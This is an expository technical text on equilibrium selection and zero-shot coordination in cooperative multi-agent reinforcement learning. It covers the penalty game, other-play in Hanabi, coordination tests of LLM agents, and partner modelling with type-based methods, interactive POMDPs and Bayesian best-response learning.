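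In the penalty game, exploration also favours the safe action, a1, because it earns the most on average while the partner still chooses at random. Both agents therefore come to prefer a1, and each one's choice gives the other more reason to keep choosing it. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term relative overgeneralisation for when an inferior action looks better because it earns more on average across the partner's actions. Claus and Boutilier found that with k = −100 the agents were virtually certain to end at a1, and that they reached an optimal pair more often as the penalty approached zero. The shares calculated above for alternating maximisation follow the same pattern.

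More information during training does not necessarily help. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observed their partner's actions and estimated the value of every joint action, but these agents did only slightly better in the two-action game. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for a newer method, in which a separate program called a critic judges the agents' actions during training. The agents played the climb game, which is similar to the penalty game and has a single best pair of actions, worth 11. Agents that started with uniformly random policies ended at an inferior pair whether the critic saw both agents' information or only one agent's.

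*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves for a family of learning rules that players who start close enough to a strict equilibrium will converge to it. An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse. All three pure equilibria of the penalty game are strict, so under these rules the players' starting policies affect which one they reach.

Researchers have designed training methods to reach the best equilibrium. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests one such method on several games, including the penalty game with k = −100. A method that always succeeded would still leave two equilibria to choose from, because both agents playing a0 gives the same reward as both playing a2.

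### The cost of assuming that the partner will match

If two planners each solve the penalty game perfectly and break the tie at random, they earn (10 + k)/2 a round on average. When k = −100, this is −45, although both solvers return a value of 10.

The 10/11 threshold also depends on the penalty k. If the partner plays only a0 or a2, and plays a0 with probability p, then a0 beats the safe action only if p is above −k/(10 − k). The table uses the five penalties from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), which runs learning algorithms on the penalty game.

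| Penalty k | Expected reward if both break the tie at random | Playing a0 beats a1 if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0% |
| −25 | −7.5 | 71% |
| −50 | −20 | 83% |
| −75 | −32.5 | 88% |
| −100 | −45 | 91% |

With no penalty, two planners who toss coins earn more on average than the 2 they would get from the safe pair. The two options are equal at k = −6, and the safe pair is better when the penalty is larger. The assumption about the partner is therefore tolerable when the penalty for a clash is small, even if the assumption is often wrong.

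With k = −100, the agent needs very good evidence that its partner runs the same plan before it plays its half. In a population where some partners run exactly that plan and the rest choose between a0 and a2 at random, half of the random partners will match the agent by luck. The agent should therefore play its half only if more than 9/11 of the population, about 82%, runs the same plan. The solver's value is 10 whatever that share is.

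### Why self-play is safer in zero-sum games

Solving a game for both sides and playing one half works much better in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game a player can look for the policy with the best worst case, called a minimax policy, which guarantees

v = max over π₁ of ( min over π₂ of V(π₁, π₂) )

where V is the first player's expected payoff. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the second player has a policy that holds the first to exactly v, provided that the players may randomise and have finitely many actions. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability one third earns 0 on average against any opponent, however strange.

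In these games, an equilibrium consists of two minimax policies. An agent that plays its half gets at least v whatever the opponent does, so it doesn't need to assume anything about the opponent. The result is still v if the two agents play halves of different equilibria, because the agent's half guarantees it at least v and the opponent's half limits it to at most v. The crossed value in the swap test therefore equals the matched value.

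The guarantee holds for the minimax policy, so a self-play program has it only if training reaches that policy. This can be harder than in a cooperative game. In rock-paper-scissors, alternating best responses cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever, so a program needs some correction, such as averaging its policies over the course of training. With a shared reward, the same procedure always stops, because both agents are increasing the same reward.

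But when the reward is shared, an agent that plays its half of an equilibrium is only sure to earn the equilibrium reward if its partner plays the matching half. In the penalty game, an agent that plays its half of an optimal solution can lose 100. The agent could instead choose the action with the best worst case, a1, which never earns less than 0. No policy guarantees more, because against a partner that tosses a coin between a0 and a2, those two actions each earn −45 on average and a1 earns 0. This guarantee is small compared with the 10 that an optimal solution earns, and it protects against a partner that tries to lower its own reward. Self-play does not aim for this guarantee, since it trains each agent only for the partner it has in training. The section on working with people describes an experiment in Overcooked that tests how much this matters in practice.

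### When the approach is justified

The assumption about the partner is sound when something outside the model makes it true. The clearest case is a single designer who installs both halves of the same solution. But if the designer later retrains only one of two warehouse robots, they may end up with halves of different solutions, as if they came from different companies.

Two designers can also get matching halves of a joint plan by running the same solver with the same rule for breaking ties. They need the same model with the actions in the same order, and the same random seed if the solver uses chance. They must also agree on which agent is agent 1 and which is agent 2. In the version of the penalty game in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, the agents earn 10 when one plays its first action and the other its third, and k when both play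 the first or both play the third. A solver might return "agent 1 plays its first action, agent 2 its third" to both designers. If each designer takes their own agent to be agent 1, both agents play their first action and, when k is −100, lose 100.

The agents can also fail to coordinate if their models differ slightly. If the designers estimate the rewards from data, one may get 10.01 for the a0 pair and 9.99 for the a2 pair, while the other gets the reverse. Neither solver then finds a tie, so the shared tie-breaking rule never applies, and each agent plays its half of a different pair. A rule that treats nearly equal values as ties makes this less likely.

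The simplest safeguard is to agree on the plan beforehand. In the penalty game, the designers only have to tell each other "a0" or "a2". In a larger task, they could exchange the joint policy and specify which agent plays which half. They can also leave the choice to chance if both agents use the same source of randomness. You et al. describe an earlier solver that does this by giving all agents the same pseudo-random numbers. Designers who have no contact need a tie-breaking rule that each would arrive at alone.

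## Choosing the same joint solution without communication

Designers who work separately might base their tie-breaking rule on an existing convention, the names of the actions, the payoffs or the symmetries of the task.

### Conventions and orderings

*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) divides solutions to the coordination problem into those based on communication, learning and convention. A designer who imposes a convention restricts which optimal joint actions the agents consider, as a country does when it requires everyone to drive on the right.

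An ordering is about the simplest convention. The designers number the agents and each agent's actions, then write every joint action as a list of action numbers. If several joint actions are optimal, the agents play the one that comes first in dictionary order. In the penalty game, the optimal joint actions are (1, 1) and (3, 3), so both agents play action 1 (a0) and earn 10, however large the penalty.

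The rule also works when actions can fail. In Boutilier's example, two agents each try to move left or right, end up on the wrong side 10% of the time, and earn 1 if they finish in the same place. If both aim for the same side, they succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they aim for opposite sides, they succeed with probability 0.18. Agents that choose at random therefore average 0.5, while agents that put "left" before "right" average 0.82.

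Boutilier extends this to longer tasks by treating each state as a separate game, in which the payoff of a joint action is its long-run value. If the agents can compute these values and coordinate in every state, they follow an optimal policy for the whole task. They can use the same ordering in every state, as long as every agent can see which state they are in.

The agents don't have to understand each other's actions to use an ordering. *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011) gives the example of the joint action (3, 4), in which the first agent performs its third action and the second agent its fourth. The first agent doesn't need to know what that fourth action is, since only the second agent performs it. If the agents have no common ordering of themselves, the paper has each agent pick one at random and act on it during an exploration phase. Two agents would pick the same ordering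 half the time, so this suits agents that meet repeatedly and can tolerate some failures.

### Focal points

People often coordinate without any rule. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a friend in New York if the two had not agreed on a place. Many pairs would succeed because one place stands out to both. Schelling called such an option a focal point. He also asked people to name heads or tails, with the same prize for matching a partner on either one. Thirty-six people chose heads and six chose tails.

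In the penalty game, a0 might be a focal point because it comes first in the table. Suppose an agent expects its partner to choose a0 as often as Schelling's respondents chose heads (36 out of 42, or about 86%), and a2 otherwise. With k = −100, a0 is worth playing only if that probability is above 91%, so at 86% it would give an average payoff of about −5.7. With k = −25, the threshold is 71%, and the same focal point would be strong enough. So a focal point that works well when a mismatch only means missing the prize can be too weak when a mismatch carries a large penalty.

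Focal points also depend on labels that mean the same thing to both agents. Hu and colleagues study the case where agents share no such labels. The general problem, which they call zero-shot coordination, is for agents that never trained together to cooperate well the first time they meet.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for a way to choose among equilibria using only the structure of the game. Two of their criteria are payoff dominance and risk dominance.

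One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player earns more in it. In the penalty game, this rules out the a1 pair, which earns only 2, but leaves a tie between the a0 pair and the a2 pair.

Risk dominance compares equilibria by how much a player loses by departing from each one alone. When each player has two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. Comparing a0 with a1 therefore requires leaving a2 out of the table. A player who abandons the a0 pair then loses 10, and one who abandons the a1 pair loses 2. The products are 100 and 4, so a0 risk-dominates a1. Between a0 and a2, every loss is 110 when k = −100, and the result is another tie.

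Despite its name, risk dominance therefore doesn't favour the safe action here. Playing a0 is dangerous because the partner might play a2, and the comparison between a0 and a1 doesn't include that possibility.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory also gives a solution that does not depend on arbitrary labels, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, and this property matters more in this game. Exchanging the names a0 and a2 leaves the payoff table unchanged, so the solution must give both actions the same probability. If the partner plays each of them with probability p, a0 earns (10 + k)p on average, since it earns nothing when the partner plays a1. When k is below −10, this is negative for any positive p, whereas a1 never earns less than 0. Both agents playing a1 is then the only equilibrium that treats a0 and a2 alike,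 even though both dominance criteria rank it last.

Treutlein and colleagues add that computing Harsanyi and Selten's full solution is infeasible for large games. Other-play uses the same idea about labels but works with ordinary training methods.

### How other-play works

In other-play, an agent trains with a partner that may have used different labels for the same task. Hu and colleagues begin with the task's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a one-to-one relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the task unchanged:

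- Pr(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = Pr(s′ | s, a)
- R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

where a is a joint action, and the observation probabilities satisfy a similar condition. In a square room with a goal in the middle, for example, a robot's designer can exchange left and right, provided that the actions "move left" and "move right" change places too.

Applying φ to a policy gives another policy that does the same thing under the new labels. Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest V(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

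OP(π) = the average of V(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

Hu and colleagues prove that this equals the value the agents would get if each independently played a randomly relabelled version of its half of the joint solution.

The penalty game has two symmetries, one that changes nothing and one that exchanges a0 and a2 for both agents. If the joint policy is "both play a0", the relabelled partner plays a0 half the time and a2 half the time, so the other-play value is (10 + k)/2, which is −45 when k = −100. Neither symmetry changes a1, so "both play a1" keeps its value of 2. Other-play therefore chooses the safe action, a1, when (10 + k)/2 < 2, or k < −6. The threshold is the same for two planners who break the tie at random, because other-play treats any choice between symmetric options as random.

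A programmer can add this to an existing self-play method by changing the environment. At the start of each training episode, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent and uses it to translate that agent's observations and actions. In the penalty game, the program would sometimes carry out a2 when an agent chose "a0", so the agent would learn to prefer a1.

In the lever game from the section on testing, a method that only looks for the highest team reward would never choose the lever worth 0.9, but other-play does. The game's symmetries rearrange the nine levers worth 1 in 362,880 ways but never move the lever worth 0.9. An agent that picks one of the nine has a 1/9 chance of matching its partner, so its expected reward is 1/9, compared with 0.9 for the remaining lever. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues with 30 training runs, other-play agents earned 0.9 both in training and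 with agents from other runs, while self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed with agents from other runs.

But if the odd lever were worth only 0.1, the designers would do slightly better by picking at random among the other nine, which gives an expected reward of 1/9. Other-play also selects this strategy.

Choosing the odd lever also makes sense only with a suitable partner. A self-play partner always pulls one of the nine levers worth 1, so an other-play agent earns nothing with it. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent facing a population of self-play agents does best by picking among those nine. Other-play is a rule for designers who expect each other to use it. Hu and colleagues argue that if the designers have no common labels, any learning method they choose must produce each relabelled version of a policy equally often. Other-play finds the policy that earns most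 under this restriction, so neither designer gains by switching to another method.

### Other-play in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, the maximum score is 25, and the five card colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 symmetries. Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD, an existing self-play method. They also tested an auxiliary task in which the agent learns to predict whether its cards are playable. They trained twelve models for each combination, using four network designs with three random seeds each.

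| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play raised cross-play from 2.52 to 15.32 with almost no loss in self-play. But the auxiliary task, which has nothing to do with symmetries, raised it even more, to 17.65. Hu and colleagues think the task helps because it encourages agents to act on confident predictions about their cards. With other-play, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly across runs, while those with larger networks developed different strategies.

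Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In the 20 comparisons on the same deck, the other-play agent scored higher in 15 and tied in two. Pairs kept their points after a third mistake, so these averages are higher than under the rule that sets such games to zero. The self-play agent did badly with people although it had scored 20.99 in cross-play with runs that differed only in their seeds.

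Even with other-play, agents score lower in cross-play than in self-play, by more than eight points without the auxiliary task. One of the agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so relabelling them doesn't discourage it. Another run could equally use colour hints to mean "play your first card".

### When other-play has several optima

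Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap in Hanabi comes from a fundamental problem with other-play rather than from imperfect training. Hu and colleagues' argument assumes that only one policy maximises the other-play objective. Treutlein and colleagues show that several policies can maximise it, and that these policies may be incompatible.

Their example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents earn 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. Each sees what the other did before the second round. Because they have no way to tell the levers apart, both agents choose at random in the first round. If their choices don't match, they choose at random again. If they do match, the agents can use the match to coordinate in the second round in two ways, since both can repeat their lever or both can switch.

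Each of these policies earns 0 on average in the first round and 0.5 in the second. Other-play rates them equally, so designers who avoided an arbitrary choice between the levers still face one between the policies. If one agent repeats and the other switches, they fail in the second round whenever they succeeded in the first, and their average total is −0.5. If the designers' training runs find each policy half the time, their agents can expect an average total of 0, no better than agents that choose at random in both rounds.

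To study this precisely, Treutlein and colleagues define the label-free coordination problem:

1. The designers agree on a learning algorithm.
2. Each designer receives the same task with randomly assigned labels.
3. Each designer uses the algorithm to train a joint policy and keeps one agent's half.
4. The agents play together in the original task.
5. The designers look for the algorithm with the highest average score over all the ways of assigning labels.

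Other-play is not optimal for this problem if separate runs can learn incompatible policies. Treutlein and colleagues therefore add a tie-breaking step and prove that the resulting algorithm is optimal. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. To score a policy, the designer feeds the records of many games into a neural network with random weights, which outputs a number for each game, and averages the numbers. If every designer creates the network from the same random seed, they all rank the policies the same way.

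The score must not depend on labels, so the program first rewrites each record. It replaces the first action with 0, the next new action with 1, and so on. An agent that pulls left twice and one that pulls right twice both produce 0, 0, while an agent that switches produces 0, 1 whichever lever it started with. This lets the network distinguish repeating from switching without using the levers' labels.

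In tests on two small games, tie-breaking brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical best. Each designer needs enough runs to find the highest-ranked policy. If there are two policies and each run is equally likely to find either, a designer misses the higher-ranked one a quarter of the time with two runs and about once in 256 times with eight.

Treutlein and colleagues themselves find this solution unsatisfactory. The designers wanted to avoid arbitrary conventions, but a shared random network is one. If they can share the network, they may also be able to share a simpler rule, such as "repeat what worked". That rule might at least occur to both designers independently.

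In another of their games, exactly one agent should switch levers after a mismatch. One agent has an extra task in a later round, and other-play uses this difference to decide which agent switches. But nothing about the extra task suggests whether the agent that has it should switch. If the agents' designers make different choices, either both agents switch or neither does. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both agents to choose at random after a mismatch, but tie-breaking cannot select this policy because other-play never learns it.

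In another proposed version of the problem, designers may agree on the general idea of an algorithm but not on seeds, parameters or code. The line between an idea and an implementation detail is admittedly vague. The earlier result of Wolski and colleagues on the game Yokai is encouraging, because versions of other-play with different technical details worked together about as well as runs of a single version.

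### Methods that need no list of symmetries

The original other-play method requires someone to supply the symmetries. In Hanabi, that means noticing that colours are interchangeable, but symmetries in other tasks can be hard to spot. Finding them by computer is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case.

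In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) instead learn relabellings from trained agents. An ordinary symmetry has to preserve every rule of the task, while an expected return symmetry only has to turn one optimal self-play policy into another. These policies still try inferior actions some of the time. Suppose that two matching joint actions lead through different states but earn the same total reward. Exchanging them changes how the task unfolds, so the exchange is an expected return symmetry but not an ordinary one. Expected return symmetries include all the ordinary ones and others besides, so an agent trained with them must coordinate with a wider range of partners.

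In their Hanabi experiment, each simulated designer trained six self-play policies, searched for relabellings that kept the policies' scores high, and used the best eleven relabellings for other-play. This raised the average cross-play score to 21.64, compared with 8.61 for other-play with all 120 colour symmetries and 4.02 for self-play. All three methods scored about 24 in self-play. The scores are not directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, who used a different base method.

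The results in OvercookedV2 are weaker. On one layout, cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because the agents got worse at the task. The method also fails in the game with two levers and two rounds, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch". Muglich and colleagues show that a third lever solves the problem. After a match, repeating is the only way to coordinate, since switching leaves two levers to choose from. After a mismatch, both agents can move to the one lever that neither has pulled.

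*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler method. Many training programs give an agent a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, so that it keeps exploring. The method makes this bonus much larger than usual. After training, each agent takes the action its policy makes most probable.

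They prove that if the bonus is large enough, training leads to the same joint policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects all the task's symmetries. The proof covers an idealised case with a separate entry for every possible history and exact, continuous updates. An earlier version also covered ordinary step-by-step training, but they found an error in that part of the proof and withdrew it.

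A large bonus keeps the partner unpredictable during training, so the agent has to find an action that works without relying on a convention. In the penalty game, if the partner chooses almost at random, a0 is worth about (10 + k)/3 and a1 about 2/3, so the agent prefers a1 when k is below −8. When k is between −8 and −6, the method gives a worse answer than other-play. At k = −7, for example, a0 and a2 both look better than a1, but agents that choose between them separately average 1.5 instead of the safe 2 from a1.

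In two-player Hanabi, the size of the bonus strongly affected cross-play scores. With a coefficient of 0.01, agents scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With 0.05, they scored 24.48 and 24.45, slightly above the previous best cross-play score of 24.30 from a specialised method. The designers would not have to choose exactly the same coefficient, since agents trained with different but similarly high values also worked well together. But all these agents came from one research group's program.

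The method can also prevent good coordination. Forkel and colleagues use another game in which Bob has to guess whether Alice sees a cat or a dog, with the same rewards for his guess as in the button game. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which doesn't affect the reward, but Bob has no way to know which setting means "cat". She can also reveal the animal, which reduces their reward by 3, or end the game for a reward of 1. With a suitable bonus, the agents learn to reveal the animal and earn 7. When revealing it reduces the reward by 8, they would still earn 2 by doing so, but they end the game for 1. The bonus has to be large enough to keep them from developing a private code, and Bob's guesses are then too unreliable during training for Alice to risk the larger reduction. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents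 could hardly learn the game.

All these methods remove arbitrary choices, but some tasks require one. If two agents must pick the same card out of five identical ones, they have to base their choice on something that happens during play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* lets them point at cards for seven steps before they choose. Each agent also receives a map of its partner's network attention and learns to focus on the same objects. This combination scored highest in cross-play among the methods tested, both in the card game and in two larger tasks. However, sharing attention maps is a form of communication, and a partner from another developer may have no such map to share.

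### Agreeing on the rule

Every rule in this section works only if both developers use it. Suppose one developer orders the actions from first to last, so its agent plays a0. A second orders them from last to first, so its agent plays a2. A third uses other-play, so its agent plays a1. When any two of these agents meet, or two copies of one, they receive the payoffs of the penalty game. The developers therefore face the same coordination problem as their agents, but they choose between rules instead of actions.

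Even if the agents can't communicate, their developers usually can before deployment. They could build a single agent together or agree on a set of agents with compatible policies. If that is too difficult, they could agree only on a procedure for situations where a coordination failure would do the most harm. Without some agreement, a developer can't establish that an agent is safe by testing it in isolation, because the outcome also depends on how others design their agents. Agreement is harder when the developers want different things, since they may then prefer different equilibria and disagree about which is fair. They may also have to coordinate their agents' initial beliefs, as discussed in the section on which partners to expect.

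This is a practical problem for agents based on language models, because different companies' models already work side by side, for example on the same code. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models find a common solution from a written description of the task. Its main example is a version of the cat-and-dog game in which revealing the animal lowers the payoff by 5, so a pair with no agreed signal can still be sure of earning 5.

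Pairs of different models averaged well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that any meaning of the light was arbitrary, but still used "on" for "cat" and said this was usual. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant "dog". Each model treated its own guess as a focal point.

The models behaved differently when the wording changed, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models revealed the animal more often. When the researchers told each model that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 revealed the animal in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It almost always switched the light on, so Bob could learn nothing from the light.

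More capable models were not reliably better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe policy in the original version, while several larger ones did not. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to reveal the animal more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same written principles for coordinating with unknown partners, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. With these principles, the models consistently chose to reveal the animal and earned 5. The principles are general and don't specify a code for the light, so they are close to the kind of agreement that Treutlein and colleagues would allow. But the developers still have to agree on the text and give it to all their agents.

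## Learning the partner as part of the environment

If the partner's developer has not agreed to a rule for breaking ties, the agent has to predict what this partner will do. Its model of the partner can be crude or detailed.

### The partner as noise

The crudest model treats the partner as noise and gives each of the partner's actions a fixed probability. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) applies this model to a version of the tiger problem where each agent receives its own reward of 10 for opening the treasure door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. The agent assumes that at each step its partner opens the left door with probability 0.1, the right door with probability 0.1 and neither with probability 0.8.

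As in Dec-Tiger, an agent that hears two sounds from the left is 97% sure that the tiger is behind the left door if no door opened between the sounds. With this partner, there is a 20% chance that one did, so the probability falls to 95%. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 4.8 on average instead of 6.7.

More seriously, the probabilities never change, so the agent can't learn from what its partner does. In the penalty game, an agent that gives each of the partner's actions a probability of one third plays a1 in every round. If the partner always plays a0, the agent earns 0 every round, even after seeing a0 a thousand times. Learning accurate frequencies would not always help. A partner that alternates between a0 and a2 is perfectly predictable, but an agent that knows only that each of these actions occurs half the time still plays a1.

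### A list of candidate types

An agent can learn about its partner by starting with several hypotheses about how the partner behaves. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call this the type-based method. A type is a complete rule for the partner's behaviour. They treat each type as a black-box program that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each action. An expert can write the types, or a program can generate them from past data.

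The agent updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. In the version that *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) uses, the probability of type θ after history H is

Pr(θ | H) = η × P(θ) × the product of the probabilities that θ gave to the partner's actions so far

where P(θ) is the probability before the first meeting and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected payoff, averaged over the types.

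Suppose that the agent in the penalty game considers three types of partner. Each type has a different favourite action, which it plays 90% of the time, and it plays each of the other two 5% of the time. The agent starts by giving each type a probability of one third, and the partner always plays a0. After one round, the agent is 90% sure that the partner is the a0 type, but it still sees about a 9% chance that the partner will play a2, so it plays a1 again. After two rounds, it is more than 99% sure of the type. It now expects 3.7 from a0 and 0.1 from a1, so it switches to a0 in round 3.

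The agent learns quickly because the list rules out nearly everything a partner might do, but this also makes the method fragile. Suppose the partner repeats the cycle a0, a0, a2 forever. In the first six rounds the agent sees a0 four times and a2 twice. This favours the a0 type, even though that type plays a2 only 5% of the time, and every further cycle makes the agent more confident in it. From round 7 onwards the agent always plays a0 and earns 10, 10 and −100 in each cycle, an average of about −27 per round.

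*An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* avoids this problem by assuming that the true type is on the list. The game theorists Kalai and Lehrer proposed a weaker condition. As Albrecht and colleagues explain, if the agent's beliefs give a positive probability to everything that can actually happen, its predictions become arbitrarily close to the partner's true behaviour. The condition also applies to endless histories, so it fails here, because none of the three types gives the endless cycle a positive probability.

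Albrecht and colleagues also show that multiplying probabilities can lead to wrong beliefs, and they study other update rules for partners that switch between types. They propose a statistical test that the agent runs during play, for cases where its list of types may be wrong. In the example, the test could compare how often an a0 type would choose a2 (5%) with how often the agent sees its partner choose a2 (33%).

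The update rule also requires the agent to see its partner's actions. *RecBayes* (2025) removes this requirement by training a neural network to recognise known teams and tasks from the agent's own partial observations. It worked in simulated tasks with up to nearly a million states, but the agent must have met the team before.

### A partner that models the agent

A partner may choose its action by predicting what the agent will do, and a list of fixed habits describes such a partner badly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi designed the interactive POMDP for this case. In an ordinary POMDP, the single-agent version of a Dec-POMDP, the agent keeps probabilities for the hidden state of the world. An interactive POMDP adds a model of the partner to that hidden state. The model can describe the partner as a simple machine without beliefs, or as a decision-maker that has its own beliefs and preferences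 and chooses the best action given them.

After each step, the agent updates its beliefs in two stages. It first predicts what the partner did by solving the partner's decision problem, and works out what the partner may have observed and concluded. It then adjusts the probability of each possibility to fit its own observation.

In the tiger problem, suppose that neither the agent nor its partner knows where the tiger is, and that the agent knows its partner doesn't know. Both listen, and the agent hears the tiger on the left. It now believes with 85% probability that the tiger is there. Since the partner's hearing is also 85% accurate, the agent believes with 74.5% probability that the partner heard the tiger on the left too.

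Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also let doors creak when they open, and each agent hears the creaks with 90% accuracy. An agent that hears a creak can infer that its partner has probably reset the tiger's position, so it can disregard earlier growls. If an agent with no initial information about its partner's beliefs listens and hears a growl on the left and no creak, the interactive model gives a 97% probability that the partner will listen next, while the noise model still gives 80%. The two models give the same value in a one-step task. With two steps, the interactive model does better because it accounts for how many steps the partner has left, and with three it also gains from tracking the partner's beliefs.

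The partner's model may contain a model of the agent, which contains a model of the partner, and so on endlessly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore cut the sequence off. A level-0 agent treats its partner as noise, a level-1 agent considers partners at level 0, and a level-2 agent considers partners at levels 0 and 1. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) uses similar levels for tasks where the agents can see the state, and its level-0 agents assume that the other agent acts at random.

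In the penalty game, a level-0 agent that expects a random partner plays a1. A level-1 agent predicts this and also plays a1, as do agents at every higher level. If level 0 instead assumes that the partner plays a0 95% of the time and a2 otherwise, a0 has an expected payoff of 4.5 and agents at every level play a0. Deeper reasoning only carries the level-0 assumption forward, so an agent and a partner that start from different assumptions can still lose 100, however deeply they both reason.

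An agent also can't represent a partner that reasons at its own level or above. Adding levels helps but takes much more computation. If the agent considers M models at each of l levels, it has to solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels, and even one of these is hard to solve. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduce the work by tracking a random sample of possible states and partner models, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of levels.

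### The best-response model

*Best Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2014) describes the partner without assuming that it is rational. The partner has an internal state m, which contains whatever it remembers. It also has a policy π₂(a₂ | m), which gives the probability of each action, and an update rule β(m′ | m, a₂, o₂), which gives the probability of its next internal state after it takes action a₂ and observes o₂.

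If the agent knew the partner's action at every step, it would face an ordinary environment. It doesn't, but the partner's internal state determines the probability of each action. So the agent adds m to the hidden state, which becomes the pair (s, m), and averages over what the partner might do. For an agent that takes action a₁, the expected reward is

R̄(s, m, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | m) × R(s, a₁, a₂)

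where the sum runs over the partner's actions. One step of the environment now involves four events: the partner acts, the world changes, both agents observe something, and the partner updates its memory. Multiplying their probabilities and adding up the cases that the agent can't see gives

D(s′, m′, o₁ | s, m, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | m) × T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) × O(o₁, o₂ | a₁, a₂, s′) × β(m′ | m, a₂, o₂)

where this sum runs over the partner's actions and observations. The partner's action and observation have disappeared from the left-hand side. What remains is a POMDP for one agent, and any standard POMDP method can find its best response.

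A model of the partner that repeats a0, a0, a2 needs only three internal states, one for each position in the cycle. An agent with this model can work out the partner's position after seeing at most two of its actions, and then earns 10 in every round. The typed agent lost 27 per round with the same partner because none of its types had this kind of memory.

The formulas treat the partner's choice as independent of the agent's choice in the same round. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents whose model predicts their own actions as well as everything else, so their own choice can be evidence about the partner's. Such an agent must extract an environment from its model to compute a best response, and the result depends on how it does this. Suppose it believes that both agents will play a0 or both will play a2, with equal probability. If it treats its own choice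 as evidence, a0 is worth 10, because choosing a0 implies that the partner plays a0 too. If it considers only what its choice causes, the partner is equally likely to play either action, so a0 is worth −45.

### Learning by counting

The best-response model requires the agent to know the environment and the partner's policy. Oliehoek and Amato's Bayesian version learns them by counting. If s̄ stands for the pair (s, m), the agent estimates

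D(s̄′, o₁ | s̄, a₁) = (times that s̄ and a₁ led to s̄′ and o₁) ÷ (times that a₁ followed s̄)

The designer chooses the starting counts. Their ratios represent an initial estimate, and larger counts represent more confidence in it. If each of three outcomes starts with a count of 1, seeing one of them once raises its estimated probability from 33% to 50%. If each starts with a count of 100, the same observation raises it only to 33.6%.

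But the agent can't see the state of the world or the partner's memory, so it doesn't know which count to increase. Oliehoek and Amato therefore make the counts part of the hidden state too, and the agent keeps probabilities over possible sets of counts. The true counts would eventually give the true probabilities, but they warn that the agent's beliefs may not converge to the true counts.

The counting formula does not include the partner's policy. The expected reward still depends on that policy, but the agent can avoid this dependence by recording the partner's last action as part of m and determining the reward from both agents' actions. The same method then works when the policy is unknown. The agent learns the combined effect of the partner and the environment without working out the partner's policy separately. An interactive POMDP, by contrast, assumes the environment is known and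 requires a set of candidate partner models.

A type predicts what the partner will do in situations the agent has never seen, while counts for those situations contain only the designer's initial guess. Counting also assumes that the partner's policy stays fixed, and the designer still has to specify the partner's possible internal states.

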